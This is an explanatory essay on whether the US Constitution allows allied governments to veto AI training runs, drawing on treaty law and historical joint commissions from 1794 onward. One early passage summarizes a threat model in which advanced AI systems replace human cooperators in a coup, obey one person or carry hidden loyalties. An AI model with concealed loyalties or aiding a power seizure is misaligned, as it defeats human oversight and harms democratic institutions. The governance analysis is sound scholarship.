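# Constitutional limits on giving foreign governments authority over activity inside the United States, and what they mean for an allied veto over AI training

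## What an allied veto over AI training would be, and which parts of the Constitution it touches

An allied compute veto is the power of one or more allied governments to stop a large AI training run in the United States. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and the largest runs occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Some researchers have proposed giving foreign governments a say over these runs so that no single government or company could use the most powerful computing alone.

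A British or Japanese veto over AI training could conflict with any of the US Constitution's clauses on who makes federal law, who carries it out, who decides cases and how the country makes agreements with other countries. No clause deals specifically with foreign vetoes, but American courts and officials faced most of these problems long before AI, in disputes over war debts, embargoes, migratory birds and lumber duties. Anyone designing an allied veto has to work with their answers.

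### Training runs, computing and keys

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including later adjustments to a finished model as well as the first long run.

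Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and says another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. A run that large would need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people.

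This bulk makes computing attractive to regulators. An official can count chips and estimate operations before a model is trained, whereas nobody can confidently predict what the model will be able to do, as Scher and colleagues point out. The supply chain is also narrow. Belfield observes that many steps in it have only one to three companies, while the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. But the number of operations becomes a less reliable measure of danger over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a run one twenty-seventh the size could produce an equally capable model after three years, and a veto tied to a fixed threshold would miss it.

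The argument for an allied veto starts from the worry that someone could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, describes how a head of state or a company executive could do this even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Advanced AI systems could replace those people, obey one person, or have loyalties that nobody else can detect. Forethought recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent stakeholders, and that both the executive and the legislature build the expertise to oversee AI projects. The report's summary does not include a foreign veto among its measures. But it does say that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to taking control. This could be an argument for an allied veto, because a president can dismiss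 a domestic regulator much more easily than a foreign government.

In this debate, a keyholder is a party whose consent a training run needs before it can go ahead. In some designs, the key is a secret number that a government uses to sign an authorization, which the chips check. In others, "key" just means a signature on a permit. In both cases, if *k* of *n* keyholders must consent, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the run. A single refusal is enough if everyone must consent. If only one consent is needed, all the keyholders must refuse to stop the run, and the arrangement protects the company more than it restrains it.

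### What the published proposals would give foreign states

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the closest proposal to an allied compute veto. The report was commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. It describes a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and either prove what the chip had done or block certain work. It lists a "mutual veto" among several ways to keep one state from pulling far ahead of the rest. In the simplest version, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding operating licenses. A narrower version would cover only new kinds of frontier training runs or large new deployments, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be harder to build. They do not expect states to use the veto often. Its purpose would be to give states that are falling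 behind leverage to get the leaders to slow down or share the technology.

They also describe a system of common rules enforced on the chips, such as a block on training above some size unless the model passes safety checks. The chips would accept a new rule only after all, or a large fraction, of the participating states had signed it. A veto over rules differs from a veto over training runs and can have the opposite effect. If every state must sign a new restriction, the state most tolerant of risk decides how strict the system becomes.

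That changes if the rules expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of perhaps three months, after which the chips would lock unless the states had signed an update or an extension. A state whose signature was needed for both could stop the whole industry by doing nothing. Their basic design avoids this by letting a fraction of the states, such as a majority, extend the old rules. In an appendix they consider keeping the veto on purpose, so that development with consequences for all humanity would have the consent of all major stakeholders. They doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They have major states or blocs in mind as keyholders, so a middle-sized ally might get only a share in a bloc's key.

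Their report also covers agreements that rely on verification alone and give no one a veto. Each state would prove that it was following the agreed norms, and if it stopped, the others would retaliate by their own means. Aarne and Petrie think these agreements would probably be more stable, because a state that discovered cheating could free itself from the restrictions at once.

Scher and colleagues would give China, which is not an ally, explicit power to block American training runs. Their draft agreement bans every run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must first report the code, the data and the expected size to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse or demand changes. The technical body can also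 order a pause if a run shows worrying signs. The United States could cancel that order, because both countries can veto the body's decisions, but the draft's article on training provides no similar way to overrule a Chinese inspector. China and the United States would be the first two members of the council that governs the agreement. Other powerful states might join later, so an ally could in principle gain some of this authority.

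The ban and the inspectors raise different constitutional problems. A ban sets a ceiling, and once the United States has agreed to it, no foreign official decides anything about a particular company. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, finds that four specify thresholds, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Agreeing to such a number is ordinary treaty-making, even if the number is unwise. An allied veto leaves the decision open and gives it to someone whom no American voter, president or senator chose.

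Belfield proposes four institutions, with domestic controls on individual training runs. Companies would notify their own government before a frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need approval from their own regulator. An international agency would harmonize and monitor the national systems. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can inspect facilities and report violations but has no authority to act on them directly (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Belfield would also have the United States and its allies carry out frontier runs together in a public-private partnership. A partner might well get a vote on the partnership's runs, depending on the charter. That would be a smaller power than a right to stop a run by a company outside the partnership, but the difference would shrink if the remaining frontier projects joined, as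 Belfield plans.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and finds that the chip mechanisms they depend on do not yet exist at the standard governance would require. The MIRI draft depends least on these mechanisms because its veto relies at first on people who are physically on site.

### Official proposals up to December 2026

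Governments have asked for less than a veto. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. The United States did not sign. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories want mandatory testing before release and ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. That body could call a meeting about a training run in Texas, but the report mentions no power to stop the run.

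Britain's "Manchester Compact" is looser still. The British Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails on November 30 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and Britain hopes to turn them into an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Only the phrase about stepping in might suggest a veto, and it does not specify who would step in. None of the four gives one country power over another's training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute had yet to publish the detailed standards.

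A veto is more likely to appear in discussions of alliances. At a lunch with G7 leaders in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set AI rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch ended without binding outcomes. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on November 10, states that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. That statement gives a reason to cooperate but grants no power. On November 12, Euronews reported in *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) that an American plan to strengthen an existing alliance had run into trouble. It is safe to say only that neither the four guardrails of the Manchester Compact nor the September call, as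 reported, contains an allied compute veto.

### A run in Texas

In a hypothetical case, a company plans a large training run at a data center in Texas. Three allied governments hold keys, and two of them must consent. Two refuse, which by the formula above, with *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, is exactly enough to stop the run. What happens next depends on what gives the refusal its force, and the case has three versions.

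- **The binding veto.** Federal law makes it illegal to start the run without two allied consents. If the company goes ahead it faces penalties, and a federal court can order it to stop. No American official can overrule the allies.
- **The advisory veto.** Federal law requires the company to get a permit from an American official, say the Secretary of Commerce, who must ask the three allies and consider their answers. The Secretary then decides, and may grant the permit over two refusals.
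- **The de facto veto.** No federal law is involved. The company has promised by contract not to proceed, or the chips will not start without two signatures, or some part of the run depends on equipment abroad.

A binding veto can easily be made to look advisory. If a statute required the Secretary to deny the permit whenever two allies refused, the allies would be making the decision, even though the Secretary signed the denial.

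### How a refusal could become law

In the United States, a company may do anything the law does not forbid. A letter of refusal from a foreign ministry therefore has no legal effect in Texas unless American law gives it one.

The ordinary way to do this is by statute. Under Article I of the Constitution, the House of Representatives and the Senate must pass the same text and present it to the President, who can sign it or veto it. Two thirds of each house can override that veto. If the President does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law unless Congress adjourns first. The Supreme Court enforces these steps. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it struck down a provision that let either house of Congress, by its own vote, cancel an official's decision to let a deportable person stay in the country. The Court held that Congress could change Jagdish Chadha's legal position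 only by passing a law.

Under *Chadha*, the House of Representatives cannot hold a veto of this sort, but the case does not settle whether the government of Japan could, because it concerned Congress's attempt to act without following its own procedure. American agencies refuse permits every day without a vote in either house, because a statute gives them that authority. The harder question for an allied veto is whether Congress may give such authority to someone outside the American government.

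International agreements offer another way, and the United States makes them in three forms. An Article II treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can defeat one when all 100 vote. A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this form in 1993, and the Senate approved it by 61 votes to 38, short of the two thirds a treaty needs. The President makes a sole executive agreement on presidential authority alone, without a vote. Franklin Roosevelt did so in 1933 when he recognized the Soviet Union and settled property claims with it, and the Supreme Court enforced the settlement in *United States v. Belmont* (1937). Other countries can hold the United States to all three, but their force in domestic law differs considerably, and a sole executive agreement is the weakest basis for telling a private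 company what it may compute.

Even a treaty made with the Senate's consent may not bind the company. Article VI of the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts distinguish between self-executing treaty provisions, which they can apply directly, and provisions that need an implementing statute first. The difference can depend on a treaty's wording. Chief Justice John Marshall drew this distinction in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a dispute over land that Spain had granted in territory the United States later claimed. The treaty's English text provided that the grants "shall be ratified and confirmed," which Marshall read as a promise that Congress would confirm them later, so the landholder lost. In *United States v. Percheman* (1833), the Court looked at the Spanish text, which meant that the grants were to remain confirmed, and reached the opposite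 conclusion about the same article.

In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the first paragraph of the article on training commits each party to ban large runs and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. This is a promise about what governments will do, much like the promise Marshall saw in 1829. A later provision requires written approval from inspectors before training may begin, and it reads more like a rule that a court could apply. A company's lawyers would still argue that this provision also addresses governments, and on the usual view only a statute can create criminal penalties.

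Under any form of allied veto, the United States could owe a duty to other states without having a rule it can enforce against a company. In *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, states carry out the restrictions domestically while other countries verify that they do. Scher and colleagues cite the international ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. That convention took effect for the United States in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the statute applying it to American industry until October 1998. For those eighteen months, the United States owed duties to the other parties that it had not yet turned into a full set of rules for American firms. In the Texas case, the allies could likewise have a valid complaint against the United States even though the company trained its model lawfully.

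Congress can also create that gap deliberately by passing a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty. When a statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, American courts apply whichever came later. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), importers of sugar from the Dominican Republic argued that a treaty entitled them to the duty-free treatment that Hawaiian sugar enjoyed. The Supreme Court held that even if they had read the treaty correctly, the later tariff statute controlled. Under *Cook v. United States* (1933), Congress must clearly express its purpose to override a treaty. Even then, the United States still owes its treaty partners what it promised. They may protest or retaliate, but they cannot get an American court to enforce the promise against the later statute.

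This limits what an allied veto could do as a check on American power. Suppose the binding veto rests on a valid treaty and a valid statute. A president who wanted the training run to go ahead could not lawfully ignore them, but the president and a majority in both houses could quickly repeal the statute and override the treaty, at least as far as American courts are concerned. The veto would therefore protect against a company or one branch acting alone, but hardly at all against a president and Congress acting together. Repeal would not affect a de facto veto, because chips that need a foreign signature to run would still need it.

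### The clauses at stake

Three constitutional rules are the most important when Congress or the President tries to give power to foreigners. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not transfer its legislative power to anyone else, although it may leave decisions to an agency if it supplies an intelligible principle to guide them. The Appointments Clause, in Article II, requires the President to nominate and the Senate to confirm the principal officers of the United States, and lets Congress authorize the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments to appoint lesser officers. The treaty power, also in Article II, allows the President to make treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about how far treaties can regulate domestic matters.

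The binding veto in Texas meets all of them if it rests on a treaty. Under federal law, two foreign governments would decide whether an American company may use its own machines on American soil, and no one would have appointed their officials as Article II prescribes. If their decision also replaced a judge's, the veto would involve Article III, which places the judicial power in federal courts. The company might also object, for instance under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Scher and colleagues mention that clause as one possible way to move American chips into monitored facilities.

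An advisory veto avoids most of this as long as the Secretary of Commerce is really free to disagree, because an American officer then makes the decision under an American statute. A de facto veto may involve no federal act for a court to strike down. The Constitution mostly restrains governments in the United States, and a company that buys locked chips or signs a restrictive contract is making a private choice unless the federal government pushed it to do so.

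## Foreign judges and joint commissions, 1794 to 1910

In November 1794, less than six years after the Constitution took effect, the United States agreed to let panels with British members decide where part of its border ran and how much money it owed. By 1910 it had also accepted foreign votes in decisions about slave ships and dams. Twice between those dates, American officials objected to a foreign court on constitutional grounds. Almost none of this came before an American court, so the record consists mainly of treaties and of what presidents, senators and cabinet members thought the Constitution allowed.

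### The Jay Treaty commissions

After the Revolution, Britain and the United States had disputes that their courts had failed to settle. British merchants could not collect prewar debts because American states had put legal obstacles in their way. The peace treaty had named the St. Croix River as part of the northeastern border, but nobody was sure which river that was. By the 1790s, the Royal Navy was also seizing American merchant ships during Britain's war with France. The two governments sent each dispute to a separate commission under the *Treaty of Amity, Commerce and Navigation* (1794), usually called the Jay Treaty after Chief Justice John Jay, who negotiated it.

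The border commission had three members. The King named one, the President named another with the Senate's consent, and those two chose the third. If the two could not agree, each proposed a name and they picked one by lot. The commissions on debts and ships had five members each, two from either side and a fifth whom the other four chose unanimously or by lot. Three members could act if they included the fifth member and one from each side, and a majority of those present decided. A board of three could therefore award money against the United States even if the only American present dissented.

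The awards were "final and conclusive," but they bound only governments. If a planter in Virginia owed money to a merchant in Glasgow and state law had blocked collection, the commissioners could order the United States to pay the merchant in coin, but they had no power over the planter. Britain likewise promised to pay American shipowners for unlawful captures, and the United States promised to pay British owners for certain captures made in American waters or by ships armed in American ports.

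The commissions had mixed success. According to *International Courts and the U.S. Constitution* (Martinez, 2011), the border commissioners agreed unanimously on the river, but the debt commission broke down in a quarrel, so diplomats had to settle the claims. The commission on ships made more than 500 awards, worth over $11 million to American claimants.

The commission also had to decide whether it could disagree with a national court. In the case of the *Betsey* (1797), Britain's highest prize court had already ruled against the American owners, and the British commissioners argued that this ended the matter. The two American commissioners and the fifth member, the American painter John Trumbull, who had been chosen by lot, held that the commission could still award compensation. The British judgment would stand, but the British government might have to pay for the loss.

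Martinez recounts that opponents of the treaty said it gave judicial power to a body that was not a federal court, because the commissioners lacked the appointment and protections that Article III requires for federal judges. A company in Texas might make the same constitutional argument today. Some opponents objected to the treaty as a whole. A petition reproduced by Teaching American History complained that it "admits another government to controul the legislative functions of the union," and that Americans could escape a bad bargain only by asking a foreign power's permission or risking war. In newspaper essays, including *Camillus No. 36* (1796), Alexander Hamilton answered the charge that the treaty exceeded the treaty power. The Senate had consented in June 1795 by 20 votes to 10, exactly the two thirds it needed.

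A commission of this kind could make the United States compensate an ally harmed by a training run, but it could not stop the run. The United States also had as many seats as Britain and an even chance at the last seat whenever it was filled by lot, whereas the allies hold all three keys in the Texas case.

### The courts for slave ships

Britain and the United States both passed laws against the slave trade in 1807, but a trader could evade them by flying another country's flag. In peacetime no navy could stop a foreign merchant ship on the high seas unless it suspected piracy. Britain therefore made treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands in 1817 and 1818 that let each side search the other's ships. The treaties also created "mixed courts" to judge the captures. Each country appointed one judge. If the two disagreed, an arbitrator from one of the countries, chosen by lot, cast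 the deciding vote.

A mixed court could free the enslaved people on board and order the ship sold. It could not punish the crew, though their own country might prosecute them. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, counts more than 600 cases and almost 80,000 people freed.

In October 1818, President James Monroe's cabinet discussed a British invitation to join the proposed courts. Attorney General William Wirt objected that the government had no authority to establish a court "partly consisting of foreigners" that would sit outside the country and whose judges Congress could not impeach. Secretary of State John Quincy Adams, who recorded the meeting in his diary, disagreed. He compared the courts to the joint commissions under earlier treaties with Britain and Spain, and said the Constitution set no limit on the power to make treaties. Wirt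 replied that those commissions had applied the law of nations, as international law was then called, while the proposed courts would enforce American statutes.

Adams soon used Wirt's argument himself. By April 1819 the American negotiator in London had instructions to decline because the United States had no territory in Africa where a court could sit and its Constitution required that judges be subject to impeachment. In later talks Adams also cited the Fifth Amendment and objected that there would be no grand jury or trial jury. American diplomats also complained that the Supreme Court could not review the decisions. *The constitutionality of international courts* (Kontorovich, 2009) quotes Adams's warning that a court with power to try the guilty could also decide the fate of the innocent, a question he said the Constitution reserved for an American's own countrymen.

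The two governments tried to avoid the problem in 1824 with a treaty that allowed searches but sent each captured ship to the courts of its own country. The Senate amended it in ways that Britain would not accept, and the United States did not join the system for almost four more decades.

Lincoln's administration joined in 1862 to keep Britain from siding with the Confederacy to reopen the cotton trade, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Mixed Slave-Trade Courts, 1862-1870* explains. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously, though it had nearly every feature that Wirt had attacked. It created courts in New York, Sierra Leone and the Cape of Good Hope, with equal numbers of British and American judges. If the judges disagreed, lots again decided which country's adjudicator would join them, and there was no appeal.

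The judges were paid until the two governments abolished the courts in 1870, but they never heard a case. Martinez thinks this was because slave traders stopped using the American flag once the treaty let British warships search ships that flew it. With no cases, no American shipowner ever lost a vessel to one of these courts and challenged the loss in federal court as unconstitutional.

### Two readings of the objection

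Legal scholars returned to this episode because of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and has not been joined by the United States. Kontorovich argues that early American statesmen considered almost the same constitutional question and decided that the country could not join such a court. For 45 years, under eleven presidents, the government refused to let an international court try Americans for slave trading. He concludes that joining a criminal court with power over Americans would be unconstitutional for at least some offenses, and that noncriminal tribunals are far less of a problem. In his view, this difference also explains why the country could accept the Jay Treaty commissions but reject the mixed courts.

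Martinez doubts that the Constitution was the main reason for the refusal. Before the War of 1812, British officers had boarded American ships and forced sailors into the Royal Navy, and Monroe's cabinet did not want to give them a new right to board. In 1819 Adams told the British minister privately that this was the real difficulty, but that he would rather not raise it officially. The constitutional objection was a more polite reason to refuse. Adams's first reaction to Wirt is hard to square with Kontorovich's statement that the cabinet was unanimous in these objections, unless Kontorovich means the position it eventually took.

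The treaty of 1824 gave Britain the right to search American ships but left out the mixed courts. This is awkward for her account, as she acknowledges, because one would expect the reverse if searches were the only serious problem. She argues that trials at home made the searches tolerable, since a British captain who abused the power would have to answer for it in an American court. That is plausible, but a sincere constitutional objection would explain the choice at least as well.

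They also disagree about whether the courts were criminal at all. The mixed courts confiscated ships but did not imprison anyone, and by the 1820s American judges routinely decided such forfeiture cases without a jury. Wirt and Adams called the statutes "penal," but lawyers also used that word for civil penalties. Martinez concedes that Adams seems to have had criminal trials in mind in a few of his letters.

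Her main argument draws on Wirt's 1818 reply. In the 1820s American statutes banned Americans from the slave trade, but most lawyers thought the law of nations still allowed it. Chief Justice Marshall held that it did in *The Antelope* (1825), a case about Africans found aboard a captured ship. So foreign judges on the mixed courts would have been enforcing an American law against Americans. Martinez argues that by 1862 the law of nations itself condemned the trade, and the objection no longer applied. Her reading fits what Wirt said better than Kontorovich's does. It is less certain that anyone in 1862 reasoned this way, since the Senate was preoccupied with the Civil War and there was no serious constitutional debate.

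An allied compute veto is easier to defend under Kontorovich's reading, because two foreign ministries that refuse consent to a training run are not conducting a criminal trial. If prosecutors charged the company's executives with going ahead anyway, an American judge and jury would still try them, although the jury could not reconsider whether the allies had been right to refuse.

The veto is harder to defend under Martinez's reading. No general rule of international law forbids large training runs, so the allies would be applying an American law to an American company. Monroe's cabinet believed that one or two countries could not change the law of nations by themselves. Martinez suggests that the nearest modern equivalent of the law of nations is either customary international law or a multilateral treaty that many countries have ratified. A pact between the United States and three allies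 would hardly qualify as either.

One difference from the mixed courts weakens the case for the veto on either reading. A mixed court had to decide whether a ship had broken a fixed rule, whereas the allies in Texas would decide whether the company could do something at all, perhaps without any rule to apply.

### A foreign appeal from the Supreme Court

A navy that captures a merchant ship in wartime traditionally brings it before a prize court in its own country, which decides whether the capture was lawful. In the United States, these cases start in a federal district court and can go to the Supreme Court. In *The Paquete Habana* (1900), the Court held that the US Navy had wrongly taken two fishing boats off Cuba during the war with Spain and ordered payment to the owners. Shipowners could not always count on the courts of a country at war to be that independent.

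Delegates to the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 agreed on an International Prize Court to hear appeals from national prize courts. It was to have 15 judges. Eight large powers, including the United States, would each have a permanent seat, and the other countries would take turns filling the other seven. The court could uphold a capture, or annul it and order the ship's return.

This would have put a court of mostly foreign judges above the Supreme Court in prize cases. Article III provides for "one supreme Court," and American officials doubted that a treaty could place another court above it. They asked the other governments for a different procedure rather than rejecting the plan.

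The result was a protocol signed in September 1910. It allowed a country with constitutional difficulties to declare that an owner could proceed against it only by a new action for damages. The international court would then decide whether the capture was unlawful and, if so, set the compensation, without affirming or reversing the American judgment. The Jay Treaty commissioners had used much the same solution against Britain in the *Betsey*.

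The difference has legal consequences, although one could call it a fiction because the foreign judges would still be deciding whether the Supreme Court had got the case right. The American judgment would still settle who owned the ship. No marshal or naval officer would take orders from The Hague, and the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if Congress appropriates it. A decision against the United States would create a debt between governments, which would be paid only if American officials chose to pay it.

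The Senate consented to the convention and the protocol in February 1911. Later that year, the House of Lords rejected the bill Britain needed to take part, and the court never opened. The episode shows what the executive branch and the Senate considered safe, but no judge reviewed the arrangement.

A treaty on AI could copy the protocol. If the United States let the Texas run go ahead over two refusals, it would owe the allies a sum set by arbitrators. This would avoid most of the constitutional problems, because the United States would still decide whether to allow the run, but it would also defeat most of the purpose of an allied veto. Compensation works reasonably well for a fishing boat, but it would be little use to allies who feared that the model would help someone seize power.

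### The International Joint Commission

The Boundary Waters Treaty comes much closer to a real veto, because it lets Canadian commissioners withhold approval from a private American project on American soil. The United States and Britain, which still conducted Canada's foreign relations, signed it in January 1909, and it took effect in May 1910.

The treaty covers two main kinds of works:

- **Boundary waters.** These are the lakes and rivers along which the border runs, such as Lake Superior and the Niagara River. A new dam, diversion or other use needs approval if it would affect the natural level or flow on the other side of the line.
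- **Rivers that cross the border or flow out of boundary waters.** A dam downstream needs approval if it would raise the water on the other side.

There are exceptions for ordinary domestic and sanitary uses of water, and for a government's work to deepen a channel or improve a harbor on its own side, if the work does not materially change the level or flow across the line. The two governments can also permit a project by special agreement. Each country keeps control of tributaries within its own territory, and the Commission has no authority over diversions there, even when they harm people across the border. Those people may sue in the courts of the country that made the diversion, with the same rights as its own residents.

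The President appoints three of the six commissioners, whom the Senate now confirms, and the other three are appointed on the recommendation of the Canadian government. Approval takes a majority of the six, or four votes. By the formula for keyholders, with *n* = 6 and *k* = 4, three refusals block a project, so either country's commissioners can block it by voting together. If the Commission splits three to three, each side reports to its own government and the governments try to reach an agreement, which the commissioners then carry out. No lottery or casting vote breaks the tie, so if the governments cannot agree, the project remains unapproved.

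The treaty limits the commissioners' discretion. It gives the two countries equal rights to use the boundary waters, each on its own side, and ranks domestic and sanitary uses ahead of navigation, and navigation ahead of power and irrigation. The Commission can attach conditions to an approval. If a project would raise the water across the border, the Commission must require suitable protection or compensation for those the project would injure.

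A private company in the United States must apply to the Commission through the American government. It also needs permission under American law, which since 1899 has prohibited dams in navigable rivers without federal consent. The American government can therefore stop a project by itself, but it cannot approve one alone when the treaty applies.

The Michigan Northern Power Company went through this procedure in the Commission's first years. It ran a hydroelectric plant at Sault Ste. Marie, Michigan, where Lake Superior drains through rapids into the St. Marys River, and in 1913 it sought approval to divert more water. The Algoma Steel Corporation wanted to do the same on the Canadian bank. Diverting more water could lower all of Lake Superior, so each project affected people in both countries. The Senate had consented to the treaty with an understanding that protected existing property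 rights at these rapids.

The Commission approved both applications in May 1914, with conditions. The companies had to build a row of gates across the head of the rapids to hold back the lake. A board of one American and one Canadian engineer would supervise the gates and try to keep Lake Superior between 602.1 and 603.6 feet above sea level. The companies finished the gates in 1921. The American plant still generates electricity, and the Commission has since changed the operating rules, most recently with a plan that took effect in 2015. The Commission therefore kept authority over the project after approving it, and for more than a century an international board has influenced how much water an American power plant may use.

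In a later case, on the Skagit River, Canadian opposition stopped an American project through negotiation, even though both the American government and the Commission had approved it. Seattle applied in 1941 to raise Ross Dam, in Washington State, which would flood several thousand acres of British Columbia. The Commission approved in 1942 on condition that Seattle compensate the province. Seattle and the province reached a deal in 1967, but by the 1970s public opinion in British Columbia had turned against the flooding, and the province asked the Commission to withdraw its approval. Under a settlement that the United States and Canada confirmed by treaty in 1984, Seattle gave up the higher dam and British Columbia agreed to supply the electricity it would have produced.

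No American court appears to have decided whether the Commission's power over American projects is constitutional. A direct challenge would be difficult to bring, partly because a 1948 executive order gave the Commission the legal immunities of an international organization. Landowners have sued the United States instead. In *Erosion Victims of Lake Superior Regulation v. United States* (1987), shoreline owners sought compensation for land they said they had lost because of the regulated lake levels. The federal appeals court ruled against them, but the case did not address whether Canadians may vote on an American power plant.

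A lawyer defending the binding veto in Texas would probably start with this treaty, which stops private conduct inside the United States, gives foreign appointees the votes to do so, and has worked since before the First World War. The company's lawyer would reply that a dam at Sault Ste. Marie physically changes the water in Ontario, whereas a data center in Texas does nothing comparable to Britain or Japan. Supporters of a veto would answer that a dangerous AI system could harm people anywhere. That may be true, but it is a prediction about events after training, while an engineer can calculate in advance how far a dam will raise a river.

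The design of an allied veto could narrow some of the other differences. Under the 1909 treaty, American commissioners hold half the seats, have the same power over Canadian dams as Canadians have over American ones, and work from stated priorities. The allies in Texas offer nothing in return, share no seats with Americans and may refuse for any reason. A joint commission on training runs would be much closer to the 1909 treaty if it had equal membership, written criteria and authority over British and Japanese data centers as well, though the allies could still block a run by voting together.

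### How much long practice counts

American courts often look to past government practice when the Constitution's text does not settle a question about the government's powers. In *The Pocket Veto Case* (1929), the Supreme Court gave great weight to long-established practice in deciding when a president could block a bill by leaving it unsigned. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), it relied on two centuries of presidential appointments during Senate recesses, although it held the appointments in that case invalid because the break was too short.

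The modern case closest to the Jay Treaty is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To end the hostage crisis with Iran, the President had agreed to stop Americans' lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a tribunal in The Hague, where Americans held only a third of the seats. The Court upheld the suspension of the lawsuits, largely because presidents had long settled claims against foreign governments and Congress had accepted the practice. The justices said they were deciding only the case before them.

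Long practice does not always make an arrangement constitutional. When the Supreme Court struck down the one-house veto in *Chadha*, Congress had put similar provisions into nearly 200 statutes over half a century. The justices thought the Constitution's procedure for making law was clear enough that this history did not matter. A company challenging an allied veto would want to argue that the veto, like the one in *Chadha*, violates an explicit constitutional procedure, and that past practice reflects only convenience.

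The age of a practice matters too, though judges disagree about how much. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), a dispute over how Congress may fund an agency, the majority relied on English and early American history. Four of the justices who joined it wrote separately to emphasize what Congress had continued to do since. The Jay Treaty commissions would qualify under either approach, but only as a precedent for paying claims. The Joint Commission has a long record but began 120 years after the founding, and the courts of 1862 have almost no record.

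How officials expressed their views also affects how much weight a court should give them. Martinez accepts that debates inside the executive branch can help show what the Constitution means, but she gives less weight to a diary and private diplomatic letters than to arguments people made and had to defend in public. This standard weakens Wirt's 1818 objection and favors the Jay Treaty, whose opponents made their constitutional case in newspapers and petitions and lost in the Senate.

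All four arrangements that the Senate approved, in 1795, 1862, 1909 and 1911, were Article II treaties. In *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, McGinnis (2009) argues that the original meaning of the Constitution probably permits international bodies to make decisions that bind Americans, but only if two thirds of the Senate agree. He thinks the higher threshold is also good policy, because Americans have so little control over foreign decision-makers once they have the power. The early record fits his view but doesn't prove it, because nobody in those years tried and failed to set up such a body by ordinary statute, and Congress later used ordinary statutes to approve trade panels with foreign members.

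*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, observes that it remains unsettled whether an international body may make binding decisions inside the United States. Very few cases address the question directly. A government defending the Texas veto could cite more than a century of Canadian votes on American dams, but no judgment upholding those votes.

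## Laws that depend on a foreign government's act or another party's consent, from 1813

American judges have said very little about commissions with foreign members, but they have repeatedly upheld a simpler arrangement, in which Congress writes a rule that starts or stops applying when something happens abroad. Lawyers call this contingent legislation. It lets a foreign government change what Americans may lawfully do by changing its own policy. A supporter of an allied compute veto would want to present an allied refusal as one more contingency.

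### Trade bans and tariffs

During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France each ordered the seizure of neutral ships that traded with the other. In March 1809 Congress responded by banning imports from both countries. The President could reopen trade with either one by proclaiming that it had stopped violating America's neutral commerce. In April President James Madison proclaimed that Britain had complied, relying on an arrangement with the British minister in Washington. The British government disavowed the arrangement, so Madison revoked the proclamation.

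The ban expired on May 1, 1810, and on the same day Congress replaced it with a law that opened trade with both Britain and France. If either country dropped its offending orders before March 3, 1811, the President was to proclaim that fact. If the other did not do the same within three months of the proclamation, the old ban would again apply to that country. Madison proclaimed on November 2, 1810, that France had complied. Britain kept its orders, so the ban on British goods returned on February 2, 1811.

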